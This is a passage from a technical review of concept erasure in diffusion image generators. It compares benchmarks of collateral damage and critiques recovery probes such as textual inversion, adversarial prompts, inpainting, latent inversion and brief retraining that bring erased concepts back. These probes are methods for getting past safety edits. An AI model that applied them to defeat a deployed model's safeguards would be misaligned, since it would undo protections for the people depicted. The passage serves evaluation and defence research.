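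One remedy is to erase only the part of the target direction that is at right angles to the neighbour's direction, (1, 2). That part is (0.4, −0.2), and erasing along it leaves the neighbour unchanged. But a prompt for the target, at (0.8, 0.6), moves only to (0.4, 0.8), which keeps 89% of its length and points in exactly the neighbour's direction. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so more of the target is normally distinct from the neighbour, but a method can still remove less without affecting the neighbour when the two are closer.

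### Objects and artists

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark covering four kinds of neighbouring concept: those that look like the target (tigers and cats), artists with similar styles, members of the same category (goldfish and guppies), and things often mentioned together (the sun and the moon). The researchers erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with five methods, used more than ten prompts per concept and generated ten pictures from each prompt. They then used CLIP to check whether each picture matched its prompt. The table gives the percentages for 15 artists and 10 objects.

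| Method | Target artist | Similar artists | Target object | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.3 | 69.0 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 21.1 | 61.0 | 41.8 | 82.7 |
| MACE | 20.2 | 49.2 | 15.6 | 66.4 |
| ESD | 15.1 | 40.3 | 24.5 | 65.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5 | 27.4 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.7 | 22.8 | 8.1 | 65.4 |

For artists, methods that suppressed the target artist better always did more harm to similar artists. The two most harmful methods were the two that use adversarial training to resist recovery. For objects, however, Receler suppressed the target far better than ESD and did no more harm to similar objects, so stronger suppression doesn't always cause more harm.

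Wei and colleagues found that CLIP is unreliable at evaluating pictures from erased models, so part of the fall may come from CLIP's errors. Amara and colleagues therefore added two checks. In the first, the language model Gemini wrote questions about each prompt and answered them from the picture. On prompts that did not ask for the erased concept, the average score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 for UCE, 68.6 for AdvUnlearn and 67.9 for MACE. These falls are smaller than those measured with CLIP, partly because the questions also cover the rest of the scene. After MACE had erased cats, a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced a landscape without the tiger, but the picture still matched the prompt on some of the questions.

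For the second check, 11 people from the researchers' institution compared pictures of permitted concepts from the original model and from models with a concept erased. They preferred the original model's pictures for quality and for having fewer distortions. With UCE, they were closer to neutral on which picture matched its label better. UCE may therefore leave similar concepts recognisable but badly drawn. An automatic score for freedom from distortion is consistent with this, as it fell from 87.7 to 72.4 after UCE erased cats.

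Erasing a concept can also damage concepts that people often mention with it, not only those that look like it. When one member of such a pair was erased, the other appeared in 70.6% of pictures with ESD and 70.7% with MACE, compared with 88.5% for the original model. This loss of about a fifth is close to the loss both methods caused for objects that look alike, which suggests that their edits partly follow associations in language. However, if some prompts named both members of the pair, the erased one could have disrupted the whole picture.

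Amara and colleagues also tried explicitly protecting similar concepts. When they erased cats while preserving tigers and panthers, the images of tigers and panthers improved, but cats gradually came back. Protecting houses, elephants and boats did not prevent the distortions. The evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a measured rate, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which protecting a closely similar concept leaves less of the target to remove.

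### Too narrow and too wide

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts. They took 79 everyday objects and described each in 64 ways, by adding or leaving out a size, a colour and a material, as in "a small red wooden car". They generated four pictures per prompt and checked them with CLIP and three vision-language models, which gave similar results.

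Erasing "car" was supposed to also erase "red car" and every other variety of car, but nothing else. As measured by CLIP, the erased models still generated concepts they should have lost in 23% to 34% of images, down from 93% before erasure. They generated concepts they should have kept in 53% to 67%, down from 92%. The damage was greatest for concepts close to the target, as in EraseBench. But most of the averages for concepts that should have been kept are lower than EraseBench's figures for close neighbours, even though they include distant concepts. The long descriptions used as prompts may be especially fragile, so these rates probably don't apply to simpler prompts.

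The same model can erase too little and too much. In one example, erasing "bird" left the model able to draw a red bird, while erasing "blue couch" stopped it from drawing a blue chair. Broad categories were particularly easy to get around, as erasing a general word evidently has little effect on more specific ones. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles, such as cars and bicycles, still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of pictures, depending on the method, compared with 96% before erasure. In seven of the eleven categories, this rate was at least 80% for every method. The lowest rates, for kitchen and indoor objects, were between 57% and 66%.

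Saha and colleagues also found damage that a simple recognition test would miss. They erased an object, then prompted for it together with a permitted one, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant", and checked whether the plant turned blue. The original model gave the second object the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52% for UCE to 61% for the method SPM. In one case, the attention map for "wooden" shifted from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird, which a detector that checked only for birds would have counted as a success.

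### Faces

Shivam and colleagues tested their steering method, CFS, on eight public figures: Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Bradley Cooper, Scarlett Johansson, Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi. Each had four neighbours. Obama's were Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln, and Johansson's were all actresses. They also used nine generic prompts, such as "formal portrait".

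To combine erasure and damage in one number, they introduced the Adjacency-Weighted Unlearning Score (AWUS). It starts from the drop in how well a picture matches its prompt:

drop = max(0, (CLIP before − CLIP after) / CLIP before)

AWUS is the average relative drop in match on target prompts minus the average relative drop on all other prompts. If the match falls from 0.300 to 0.210 for Obama and from 0.300 to 0.297 for everyone else, the drops are 0.30 and 0.01, and the score is 0.29. CFS averaged 0.296, with a drop of 0.306 on target prompts and 0.011 on the others. ESD erased more, with a drop of 0.394 on target prompts, but its drop of 0.132 on the others lowered its score to 0.262.

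Because the score subtracts damage from the drop on the target, a method with drops of 0.6 on the target and 0.3 on other prompts would score the same as one with drops of 0.3 and zero, though it would do far more damage. The damage term also combines similar concepts with generic prompts, which are probably easier to preserve. CLIP is also not very sensitive to the details of a face.

A second score, FaceAWUS, therefore uses ArcFace and leaves out the generic prompts. It measures how much the target's face changes and subtracts how much the neighbours' faces change. CFS came first on this too, with 0.636, but the other methods ranked quite differently. Concept Steerers, which subtracts a fixed vector, was second of seven on AWUS with 0.279 but last on FaceAWUS with −0.077, because it changed the neighbours' faces more than the targets'. UCE rose from fifth to second. The comparison is a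 little unfair to the adjustable methods, because the researchers set those methods' strengths to maximise AWUS. Even so, a developer who looked only at AWUS would have picked Concept Steerers over UCE, even though it did worse on faces.

The clearest result comes from a separate ArcFace test, which compared pictures made before and after steering from the same prompt and random start. An unchanged face would score 1. The average similarity was 0.160 for targets and 0.760 for neighbours, which is good evidence that CFS changes the target's face much more than its neighbours'.

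The averages include only 38 target pictures and 56 neighbour pictures, because ArcFace found no face in 20.8% of the target pictures and 3.4% of the neighbour ones, which implies about 10 of 48 and 2 of 58. Counting the two missing neighbour pictures as zero would lower the neighbour average only to about 0.73. The missing target pictures are harder to interpret, because a portrait without a detectable face doesn't show Obama's but isn't a usable portrait of anyone else either. The 0.160 average excludes them. The test also used the original model's faces as references instead of real photographs. That model drew some people inconsistently, with similarities as low as 0.15 between its own pictures of the same person, so in those cases there was little likeness to erase.

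The choice of neighbours also matters. Shivam and colleagues chose them for related roles and similar pictures. They later ranked 100 celebrities by similarity in the text encoder layer where CFS acts. Michelle Obama was closest to Barack Obama, with a similarity of 0.574, compared with 0.394 for Biden. She was not among the four people tested, but would have been a more demanding test if overlap in that layer causes the damage.

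### Shared names

*Set You Straight* provides similar evidence. When its method and several others erased 100 celebrities from one model, John Wayne was on the list to erase and John Lennon was on the list to keep. The paper describes Lennon as hard to preserve because he shares a first name with Wayne. The two men hardly look alike, so facial similarity is an unlikely explanation.

Erasing one person can affect another with the same first name because Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder reads from left to right. The embedding of "John" in "a portrait of John Wayne" doesn't depend on the surname, so it is exactly the same in "a portrait of John Lennon". An edit that changes the keys or values for that embedding changes them for both men. The surname can still separate them, because its embedding reflects the whole name. The MACE researchers had a similar concern about people called Paul.

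One pair of names is only an illustration, and *Set You Straight* does not report a rate for people with shared names. Its overall figures show that damage to other celebrities can vary between methods. The detector recognised 93.9% of the people on the keep list before erasure, 88.1% after the paper's own method and 37.9% after UCE. Measuring how much of that loss comes from names would require comparing people who only share a name with the erased person to people who only look like them.

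### Faces in video

Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, erased the faces of Angela Merkel, Obama, Trump, Biden and Queen Elizabeth, one at a time, from three video generators. They again used ArcFace to compare the generated faces with those of the real people. The scores are much lower than those of Shivam and colleagues because even the original models produced imperfect likenesses.

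| Model | Before erasure | Erased person | Four other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.258 | 0.091 | 0.189 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.385 | 0.116 | 0.254 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.414 | 0.174 | 0.380 |

Similarity for the other people fell by about 8% in HunyuanVideo, 27% in the smaller CogVideoX model and 34% in the larger one. Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to HunyuanVideo's robustness. But they also designed an extra training term for that model to preserve a different face, which may explain some of the difference.

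The damage varied widely around these averages, depending on who was erased. In the larger CogVideoX model, erasing Merkel reduced the similarity of the other four by about 16%, while erasing Biden reduced it by about 62%. The result for one person is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when a company erases the next person who asks.

### Methods that promise less damage

Two methods from 2026 set out to protect neighbours. The first, CARE, comes from Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*. It modifies an earlier method, AdaVD, which leaves the weights alone and subtracts the target's direction from the values in cross-attention. CARE first records the values of a few permitted concepts, called anchors, and changes the direction to

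d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

Here t is the original target direction, and B contains the values of the M anchors. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that are strong in the anchors. A large γ keeps the original direction, while a γ near zero gives the perpendicular direction from the earlier example, such as (0.4, −0.2).

Upman and colleagues measure damage with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures and is zero when they match. After CARE erased Snoopy, the FID was 4.43 for Mickey Mouse and 7.42 for SpongeBob. AdaVD's scores were 5.72 and 8.56, and MACE's were above 110. By this measure, CARE does the least damage.

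An appendix lists CLIP scores for how well each neighbour matched its own prompt, and these conflict with the claim that CARE does less damage. When only Snoopy was erased, the scores for Mickey and SpongeBob barely changed under AdaVD, but under CARE Mickey's fell from 26.50 to 23.92 and SpongeBob's from 27.30 to 22.74. When CARE erased Mickey along with Snoopy, Mickey scored 22.55, so the score for the Mickey it was meant to keep was closer to that of an erased Mickey than to the original. The figures may contain a mistake, because SpongeBob scored a normal 27.24 when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey, and erasing a second character should not have raised his score. Even so, the claim of less damage is not secure for characters, though it is better supported for celebrities, where the two measures agree.

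Upman and colleagues took the neighbours and the measure from the tests used for AdaVD rather than choosing them to suit CARE. But those tests were not designed around close resemblance. The neighbours for Bruce Lee are Marilyn Monroe, Melania Trump, Anne Hathaway and Tom Cruise. Using anchors related to Lee weakened erasure and increased damage to Cruise. Erasure is also sensitive to γ. At 0.10, Lee's CLIP score stayed near 30, almost as if nothing had been erased, and at 0.20 it was 17.

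Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) propose the second method, Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure (NLCE), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. NLCE finds neighbours automatically by searching a large list, such as Wikipedia titles, for terms close to the target, dropping abstract and obscure ones, and ranking the rest by visual similarity. It then weakens the target's directions in cross-attention while adding back some of what the neighbours need. Finally, it clears any parts of the picture where the target still attracts attention.

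The main tests used dog breeds and flowers from public datasets and counted all the remaining breeds or flowers as neighbours. This leaves less room for a favourable choice than a handpicked list, although Shi and colleagues still chose which breeds to erase. A classifier trained separately for each dataset judged the pictures. After NLCE erased the Bluetick hound, the classifier recognised none of the Blueticks and 75.9% of the other dogs. RECE did almost as well, with no Blueticks and 73.3% of the other dogs recognised, while the figure for other dogs after MACE was only 45.6%.

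The gap widened when the researchers erased ten breeds at once. NLCE kept 91.9% of the other breeds, compared with 19.5% for RECE and 1.5% for MACE. But it also left 26.8% of the targets recognisable, while RECE left 2.0% and MACE 0.4%. Oddly, NLCE preserved more after erasing ten breeds than after erasing one, so the two tests may not be directly comparable.

NLCE's celebrity test uses prompts that name two people, one to erase, such as Elon Musk, and one to keep. NLCE kept the second person in 93% to 97% of cases. That is useful for group portraits, but it doesn't show whether erasing Musk changes a portrait of Mark Zuckerberg on his own.

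### When a change is an error

Whether a lost ability counts as damage can depend entirely on what the developer meant to erase. Under Saha and colleagues' rule, a model's inability to draw buses after erasure counts as a success if the target was "vehicle" and a failure if it was "car", even if the model is the same in both cases.

Some changes are errors however the erased concept is defined. For example, no sensible definition of a couch includes the colour of the plant beside it. Likenesses are nearly as clear, since Biden's face is not part of Obama's, and only an impersonator or a close double would leave real doubt. Mickey Mouse and Snoopy are also separate characters, even though both are cartoon animals with black ears.

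Damage is harder to judge for styles, as with Van Gogh and Munch. In EraseBench, erasing Edgar Degas visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, another Impressionist. This is an error if the target is Degas's paintings, but partly intended if the target is a set of traits the two painters share. If the target is defined by traits, part of Receler's fall from 69.0% to 22.8% on similar artists might count as intended, but a request to erase one artist would also restrict several others.

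A measured change may not be an error. FID and the face test of Shivam and colleagues use the original model's pictures as the standard, so any difference worsens the score, even if a new portrait is just as good a likeness. The neighbours' similarity score was 0.760, while the original model's own portraits of one person from different prompts scored at most about 0.66 against each other. Those portraits had less in common to begin with, so the comparison is rough, but many of the neighbours may still have been recognisable. Comparing the neighbours' portraits with real photographs, as Ye and colleagues did, would test this better.

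## Experiments that try to recover an erased concept

A low score on ordinary prompts doesn't show whether the model has lost the target concept or only stopped producing it. Recovery probes investigate this by giving the model extra help. The help can be an input found by search, part of a picture, a generation started by another model, added noise or further training. If the concept returns, the model may have retained it, or the probe may have supplied it.

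As in the earlier church example, the control is to run the same probe on a model that never learned the target. Let r_O, r_E and r_N be the rates at which the probe produces the target in the original, erased and never-trained models. A rough measure of how much the erasure left behind is

(r_E − r_N) / (r_O − r_N)

If a probe produces the target 80% of the time with the original model, 50% with the erased model and 20% with a model that never learned the target (r_N), the erased model keeps about half the advantage that learning the target gave the original. Most recovery experiments on image generators have no figure for r_N, so readers have to judge from each probe's design how much of the target the probe itself supplied.

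### An optimised input

People who want a generator to draw their own dog can use a technique called textual inversion. The program keeps the model fixed and searches for the embedding e of an invented word that best helps the model predict the noise in a few reference pictures:

e* = argmin_e E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, [c, e])‖²

Here [c, e] is an ordinary prompt with the new embedding inserted. When the method is used to test recovery, the reference pictures show the erased target. Searching for the embedding requires the model's weights, so the test shows what someone who has downloaded the model could do.

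Lu and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between avoidance and destruction, used this and several other probes on seven erasure methods. They tested ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, but only three styles: Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. According to an appendix, the classifier's percentages cover only the objects, so the averages provide little evidence about styles and none about faces or characters.

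Lu and colleagues report that after erasure with UCE, the target concept appeared in 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts and 71.2% of images made with textual inversion. After erasure with ESD-x, the rate rose from 3.6% to 65.9%. After gradient ascent, it was 0.6% in both tests.

The contrast is informative because the probe was the same each time. If the embedding alone could produce a church, it should also have produced one in the gradient-ascent model, unless that model was too damaged to use it. But gradient ascent can overshoot, so it is a poor substitute for the missing control. Textual inversion is popular because it works for dogs the model has never seen, which also makes the 71.2% hard to interpret. One embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 768 numbers, enough to specify an unusual combination of shapes and colours that the model can already produce.

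Lu and colleagues also used UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for a string of existing words or word fragments instead of a free embedding. The encoder's vocabulary has about 49,000 entries, so each choice carries less than 16 bits of information. A short string can't describe a picture in much detail, so a success is better evidence that most of the detail came from the model. The success rates were lower, at 26.8% for UCE and 21.0% for ESD-x. The gap between the two probes was much wider for RECE, at 7.2% for optimised prompts and 58.2% for optimised embeddings. A developer who tested RECE only with prompts would greatly overestimate its security against someone who has the weights.

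In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) varied access to the model as well as the input. They erased ten everyday classes, including airplanes, dogs and trucks. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an object detector found the erased class.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
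| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

The search in the third row requires only an unerased model of the same design, not the erased model's weights. This is realistic when a company erases a concept from a public model and keeps the result private, provided its service accepts embeddings from users. Slightly altering the reference pictures before learning the embedding raised ESD's rate in that setting from 41.2% to 74.0% and UCE's from 35.7% to 54.2%. Receler, whose training includes adversarial prompts, resisted everything except a search on its own weights.

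Weng and colleagues conclude that erasure disrupts the alignment between text and images instead of removing the concept. This is plausible for the adversarial prompts, which contained only text and more than doubled ESD's rate. The 90% rates for learned embeddings are weaker evidence, because nobody measured how often the same search would produce something the model had never learned, such as a newly invented vehicle.

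### Part of a picture

An inpainting probe gives the erased model a picture of the target with part of it missing and asks it to fill the gap. The tester doesn't need the model's weights, only an editing tool that accepts a picture and a marked area. Lu and colleagues found that the task-vector model, which had resisted textual inversion, with a rate of 6.2%, could still fill in recognisable versions of *The Starry Night*.

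The probe supplied the whole painting except for a square hole covering about 19% of it. Continuing a swirl that starts outside the hole takes some skill with brushwork, but a model that had learned from other painters might manage it.

The classifier's scores are even less useful here. It recognised the object in 77.7% of the original model's completed pictures, 69.1% of UCE's and 61.7% of the gradient-ascent model's. These scores don't measure recovery alone, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part that the model had not drawn. The researchers describe the fills from gradient ascent and STEREO as showing little or nothing meaningful, yet both methods scored above 60%. A picture with a plain grey square in the middle might score almost as high, and testing such pictures would have been an easy control.

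Lu and colleagues also computed CLIP scores for the filled area alone, which avoids the problem. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, the task vector 25.9 and gradient ascent 24.8. Scores within each group typically varied by two or three points, which is more than the gap of about one point between the method with recognisable fills and one with almost none, so the example pictures are probably better evidence than either score.

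### A whole picture turned back into noise

Another probe gives the model a complete picture of the target, encoded as a starting latent. Some ways of running a diffusion model add no fresh noise during generation, so the starting latent fully determines the picture. Inversion runs this process backwards to find a starting latent from which the model will redraw a given picture. Image editors use inversion to alter real photographs.

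Weng and colleagues inverted pictures of each target and used the erased models to generate pictures from the results. When they used the erased model for both inversion and generation and left the prompt empty, the target appeared in 92.9% of pictures for ESD, 94.9% for UCE and 94.4% for Receler. When they inverted with the original model and generated with the erased one, the rates were 57.3% for ESD, 95.2% for UCE and 79.0% for Receler. Naming the target in the prompt reduced recovery, presumably because these methods teach a model to steer away from the name.

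The first three rates are suspiciously similar, given that Receler did much better than ESD and UCE on learned embeddings. A probe that gets the same result from every model may be measuring how well inversion works. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the starting latent "inherently preserves concept-related information".

Tests of their proposed defence, IRECE, also suggest that the latent was carrying the airplane. Partway through generation, IRECE uses attention maps to find where the target is forming and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. This cut the rates from above 92% to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. IRECE runs alongside the model, so a user who controls the generating program could leave it out.

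Rusanovsky and colleagues tried to rule out artificial starting points. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts and found starting latents that were about as likely to occur in random noise as the latents for ordinary pictures. They took this as a sign that the models retain the concepts, but their method, inversion, might find equally likely latents for pictures that a model had never learned.

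*TINA*, presented at a 2026 conference, made inversion without a prompt more accurate and regenerated concepts that several erasure methods had suppressed. The paper said this success "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts". The journal version, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), undermines that claim because it found that the same kind of inversion could make an untrained, randomly initialised network reconstruct the target.

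The arithmetic shows how this can happen. With an empty prompt, each backward step has the form

z_t = a_t z_{t−1} + b_t ε_θ(z_t, t)

where the noise schedule fixes a_t and b_t. Computing z_t requires the network's prediction for z_t, which is circular, so standard inversion uses the prediction from the previous step instead. The small errors this causes build up, especially without a prompt, and TINA reduces them by optimisation. But suppose the network always predicted zero. The second term would vanish, and inversion would shrink the picture's latent a little at each step. Generation would then enlarge it by exactly the same amounts and return the picture perfectly, although the network knows nothing about pictures.

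The giveaway in this example is the size of the latent. When a program adds noise to a picture in the normal way, the expected sum of the squared numbers in the latent, its energy, is

E‖z_t‖² = ᾱ_t ‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) d

Here ᾱ_t is the fraction of the picture's energy left at step t, and d is the number of values in the latent, which is 16,384 for a standard Stable Diffusion picture. Near the end ᾱ_t is close to zero, so the latent's energy should be close to 16,384. For the network that predicts zero, only the first term remains.

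TINA+ therefore penalises inversion paths whose energy falls far below the expected value. Xiang and colleagues report that this suppressed the false reconstructions in random networks. In tests on twelve erasure methods and four kinds of task, TINA+ still recovered targets from erased models, including in cases where text-based probes had mostly failed. They conclude that erasure often cuts the link between words and images but leaves the visual knowledge in the model.

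This is an improvement, and the random network is the right general kind of control, but it is a very easy one to pass. A random network has learned nothing about faces, brushstrokes or even edges, so the comparison shows only that the erased model has learned something about pictures. A model trained on everything except Van Gogh would also have learned a great deal about pictures, and might well redraw one of his paintings from a latent with normal energy, just as editing tools redraw holiday photographs that were never in the training data. Until someone tests such a model, a successful inversion is weak evidence that the erased model retains information about Van Gogh in particular.

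### A half-finished generation

Lu and colleagues also had the original model begin a picture of the target, then passed the unfinished latent to the erased model. This test requires both models and control over the generating program. When the original model ran the first 5 of 50 steps, the model erased with UCE produced a recognisable target 42.7% of the time. The rate was 62.1% when the original model ran the first 10 steps, and 78.0% when it ran all of them.

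The early steps settle the general layout, so this probe supplies a rough shape and leaves the details to the erased model. UCE's jump from 4.4% to 42.7% after a tenth of the process suggests that the edited model could still draw the details of many targets. It also fits the account that UCE works by avoidance, since the edit mostly affects how the prompt guides the image at the start.

The result for STEREO is less clear. Its rate was zero on ordinary prompts, 3.2% after 5 original steps and 21.2% after 10. Lu and colleagues treat the rise as a sign of leftover knowledge, but the original model had also run twice as many steps by then. A model that had seen trumpets but never a French horn might also turn a blurred coil of brass into something that a classifier accepts as a French horn. The rates for gradient ascent and the task vector stayed low even after 10 steps, at 3.2% and 6.1%.

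This probe could be especially useful for likenesses. A person's features emerge late in generation, so a few steps from the original model would supply little of Daniel Craig's face. If an erased model then finished the portrait as Craig, the likeness probably came from the erased model rather than from those steps. Lu and colleagues did not test faces.

### Added noise and outside guidance

Their simplest probe adds extra random noise after each denoising step, as in their proof sketch. It requires control over the generating program, but no search through the weights and no pictures of the target. Random noise contains no information about churches, so this should be the cleanest of the probes. The target appeared in 21.9% of cases for UCE, 30.7% for ESD-x and 1.1% for STEREO.

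However, the program made 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one CLIP scored as most like the target. If each ordinary picture from UCE had an independent 4.4% chance of showing the target, the chance of at least one success in 24 would be about 66%. The true figure is probably much lower, because successes tend to cluster on certain objects and prompts. Still, without a comparison to the best of 24 ordinary pictures, the 21.9% success rate for the best of 24 pictures made with extra noise doesn't show that the noise had any effect.

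In a partial comparison in the preprint's appendix, the rates with the moderate noise that common generation programs already use were 18.3% for UCE, 20.6% for ESD-x and 13.8% for ESD-u. The stronger noise raised them to 21.9%, 30.7% and 27.7%. So for UCE, most of the effect was already present with moderate noise. It is unclear whether the figures for moderate noise also come from the best of several pictures.

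In the published version, Lu and colleagues added a probe that guides generation with a classifier. They trained a small network to recognise the target in noisy latents. At each step, the program moves the latent in the direction that makes the classifier more confident:

z_t ← z_t + s · σ_t · ∇ log p(target | z_t)

Here s sets the strength of the guidance and σ_t is the current noise level. This probe found the target in 45.6% of cases for UCE and 30.2% for the task vector. When combined with added noise, it found the target in 75.6% and 35.1% of cases. The classifier has learned what the target looks like, so the probe supplies information about it. How much is hard to judge, because a classifier can recognise a church by its steeple without being able to help generate the rest of the building.

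### Resistance and general accuracy

The table below shows the main results from Lu and colleagues as percentages of cases in which the classifier found the target. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised embedding | Optimised prompt | After 5 original steps | Added noise | Classifier and noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
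| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | – | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 52.2 |

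All seven methods appear to work on ordinary prompts. The probes reveal differences between them, and the methods that resist the probes best also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent and STEREO draw unrelated concepts correctly only about half the time, compared with three quarters for UCE. The unrelated concepts were the other items in the test, so a model with churches erased had to draw golf balls and tench (a freshwater fish). Damage to concepts more like the erased one could be worse.

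A loss of drawing ability may therefore explain part of the resistance, but it can't explain all of it. The gradient-ascent model still drew about 52% of unrelated concepts correctly, roughly a third below the original model's 78% on the test concepts. If textual inversion's success rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have recovered the target in nearly half the pictures instead of 0.6%. Gradient ascent evidently affected the target specifically, though it may have done more than removal requires.

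The probes also give conflicting results for particular methods. The task-vector model looks secure against optimised embeddings and half-finished pictures, but a classifier with noise recovers the target in about a third of cases. Lu and colleagues recommend using several probes because no single one reveals every weakness. This helps find failures but not interpret them, because probes that each supply part of the target can all succeed on a model that never learned it.

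### Further training

The strongest way to help a model recover an erased concept is to train it again, which anyone with the weights and a few pictures can do. *Erased or Dormant?* tests two kinds of brief retraining on models erased with ESD and UCE, using ten objects and five painters. Each kind took less than seven minutes for one object on a single consumer graphics card.

The first is DreamBooth, which retrains the model to tie a handful of reference pictures to a rare word. It raised the average recognition rate for objects from 0.5% to 47.0% after erasure with ESD, and from 11.2% to 58.3% after erasure with UCE. The original model scored 74.9%. But golf balls still appeared in 68.5% of pictures after UCE, and DreamBooth reduced this to 15.0%, so retraining seems to have disrupted what the model could draw as well as adding to it.

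The results for styles show that the retraining supplied information. The average similarity between the pictures and descriptions of the painter's style was 0.219 for the original model, 0.093 after ESD and 0.666 after DreamBooth. For Caravaggio, the score after DreamBooth was 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. The erased model could hardly have retained more of Caravaggio's style than the original contained. Scores this high are unusual for a comparison between a picture and a phrase, so the calculation may have differed between columns. Ping Liu and Chi Zhang, who wrote the paper, attribute the increase over the original model to guidance from the reference pictures, but still treat the return of the styles as evidence that the erased model had preserved them.

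The second kind of retraining reverses ESD. Its target for the noise prediction is

ε_target = ε(anchor) + γ · [ε(target) − ε(no prompt)]

where the anchor is a broader concept, such as "building" for a church. After ESD, this restored the average for objects to 76.7%, slightly above the original model. Since the training uses no new pictures of churches, the result looks like strong evidence of stored knowledge.

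But whether this restores the concept depends on which model makes the predictions on the right-hand side. In the earlier numerical example, the original network predicted 0.3 without a prompt and 0.5 with the target's name, and ESD changed the second figure to 0.1. Suppose the anchor's prediction is also 0.3 and γ is 1. The original model's predictions give a target of 0.3 + (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.5, which restores the concept. The erased model's predictions give 0.3 + (0.1 − 0.3) = 0.1, which it already predicts, so training would change nothing.

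The paper's notation is ambiguous about whether the original model acted as a teacher, but the almost complete recovery suggests that it did. If so, the probe copied the concept back from a model that had it. That would show that an erased model can relearn the concept, but a model never trained on images of churches could presumably learn it the same way.

Fast relearning can still be good evidence that a style survived erasure, if the erased model is compared with one never trained on that style. Ren and colleagues' model, trained only on photographs, also picked up painters' styles quickly, so quickly relearning Van Gogh's style doesn't imply that the model had retained it. Researchers should measure how much faster the erased model learns the style than a model never trained on his work does from the same pictures. They can also retrain the erased model on something else and check whether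 the style returns. Erased styles returned this way during later erasures in the UnlearnCanvas tests, which is better evidence of suppression than most deliberate attempts at recovery because the later training didn't include the missing styles.

### The Harry Potter model

Researchers who study language models ran into this problem early. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make a version of Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They trained it to continue passages from the books with the generic text that a model unfamiliar with them might produce. This took about one GPU-hour. Afterwards the model seemed unable to recall the stories, and its scores on common benchmarks hardly changed.

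Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested the same model more widely in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). The forgetting held up when they asked the model to continue prompts about the books, as in the original kind of test. But on question-and-answer tasks, the model did about as well as the version that had not been made to forget. It had also lost some knowledge in related areas, much like the damage to neighbouring concepts in image generators.

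Stored knowledge is easier to test for in language models than in image generators, because a question can give away very little of the answer. A model that replies "Hedwig" to "What is the name of Harry Potter's owl?" has almost certainly stored the name. There is no equally brief question about how Van Gogh painted a sky. Asking a model to fill a hole in a picture gives away much more of the answer, like quoting most of a page and asking for the missing sentence.

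Language-model researchers have also run something close to the missing control. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text about dangerous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, far more than models given safeguards after ordinary training. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt. Retraining therefore distinguished models that had never learned the subject from models that had, but supplying the facts directly did not. If image models behave similarly, the speed of relearning should be a better test of removal than inversion or inpainting.

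### Affordable controls

Retraining Stable Diffusion without each target would take far too much compute, but some substitutes need little. One is the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from before its UnlearnCanvas training, which had never seen the benchmark's photo effects. A researcher could run each probe on both this model and the erased one. Some of the effects share names with real styles that the model already knew, so the more unusual effects would make a better test.

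For a character, the control could be a newly designed one about as distinctive as Mario. If textual inversion on the original model produces the new character as often as it produces Mario on the erased model, it could produce Mario even if the erased model retained nothing about him.

A likeness might be the easiest case. Researchers could recruit volunteers whose photographs are not online, then run the same search for each volunteer and each erased celebrity, using the same number of pictures per person. A face recogniser would compare the results with real photographs that the search had not used. If the erased model reproduced the celebrities more accurately than the volunteers, that would be good evidence that it still held some information about the celebrities' faces.

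## Audits of activations inside the erased model

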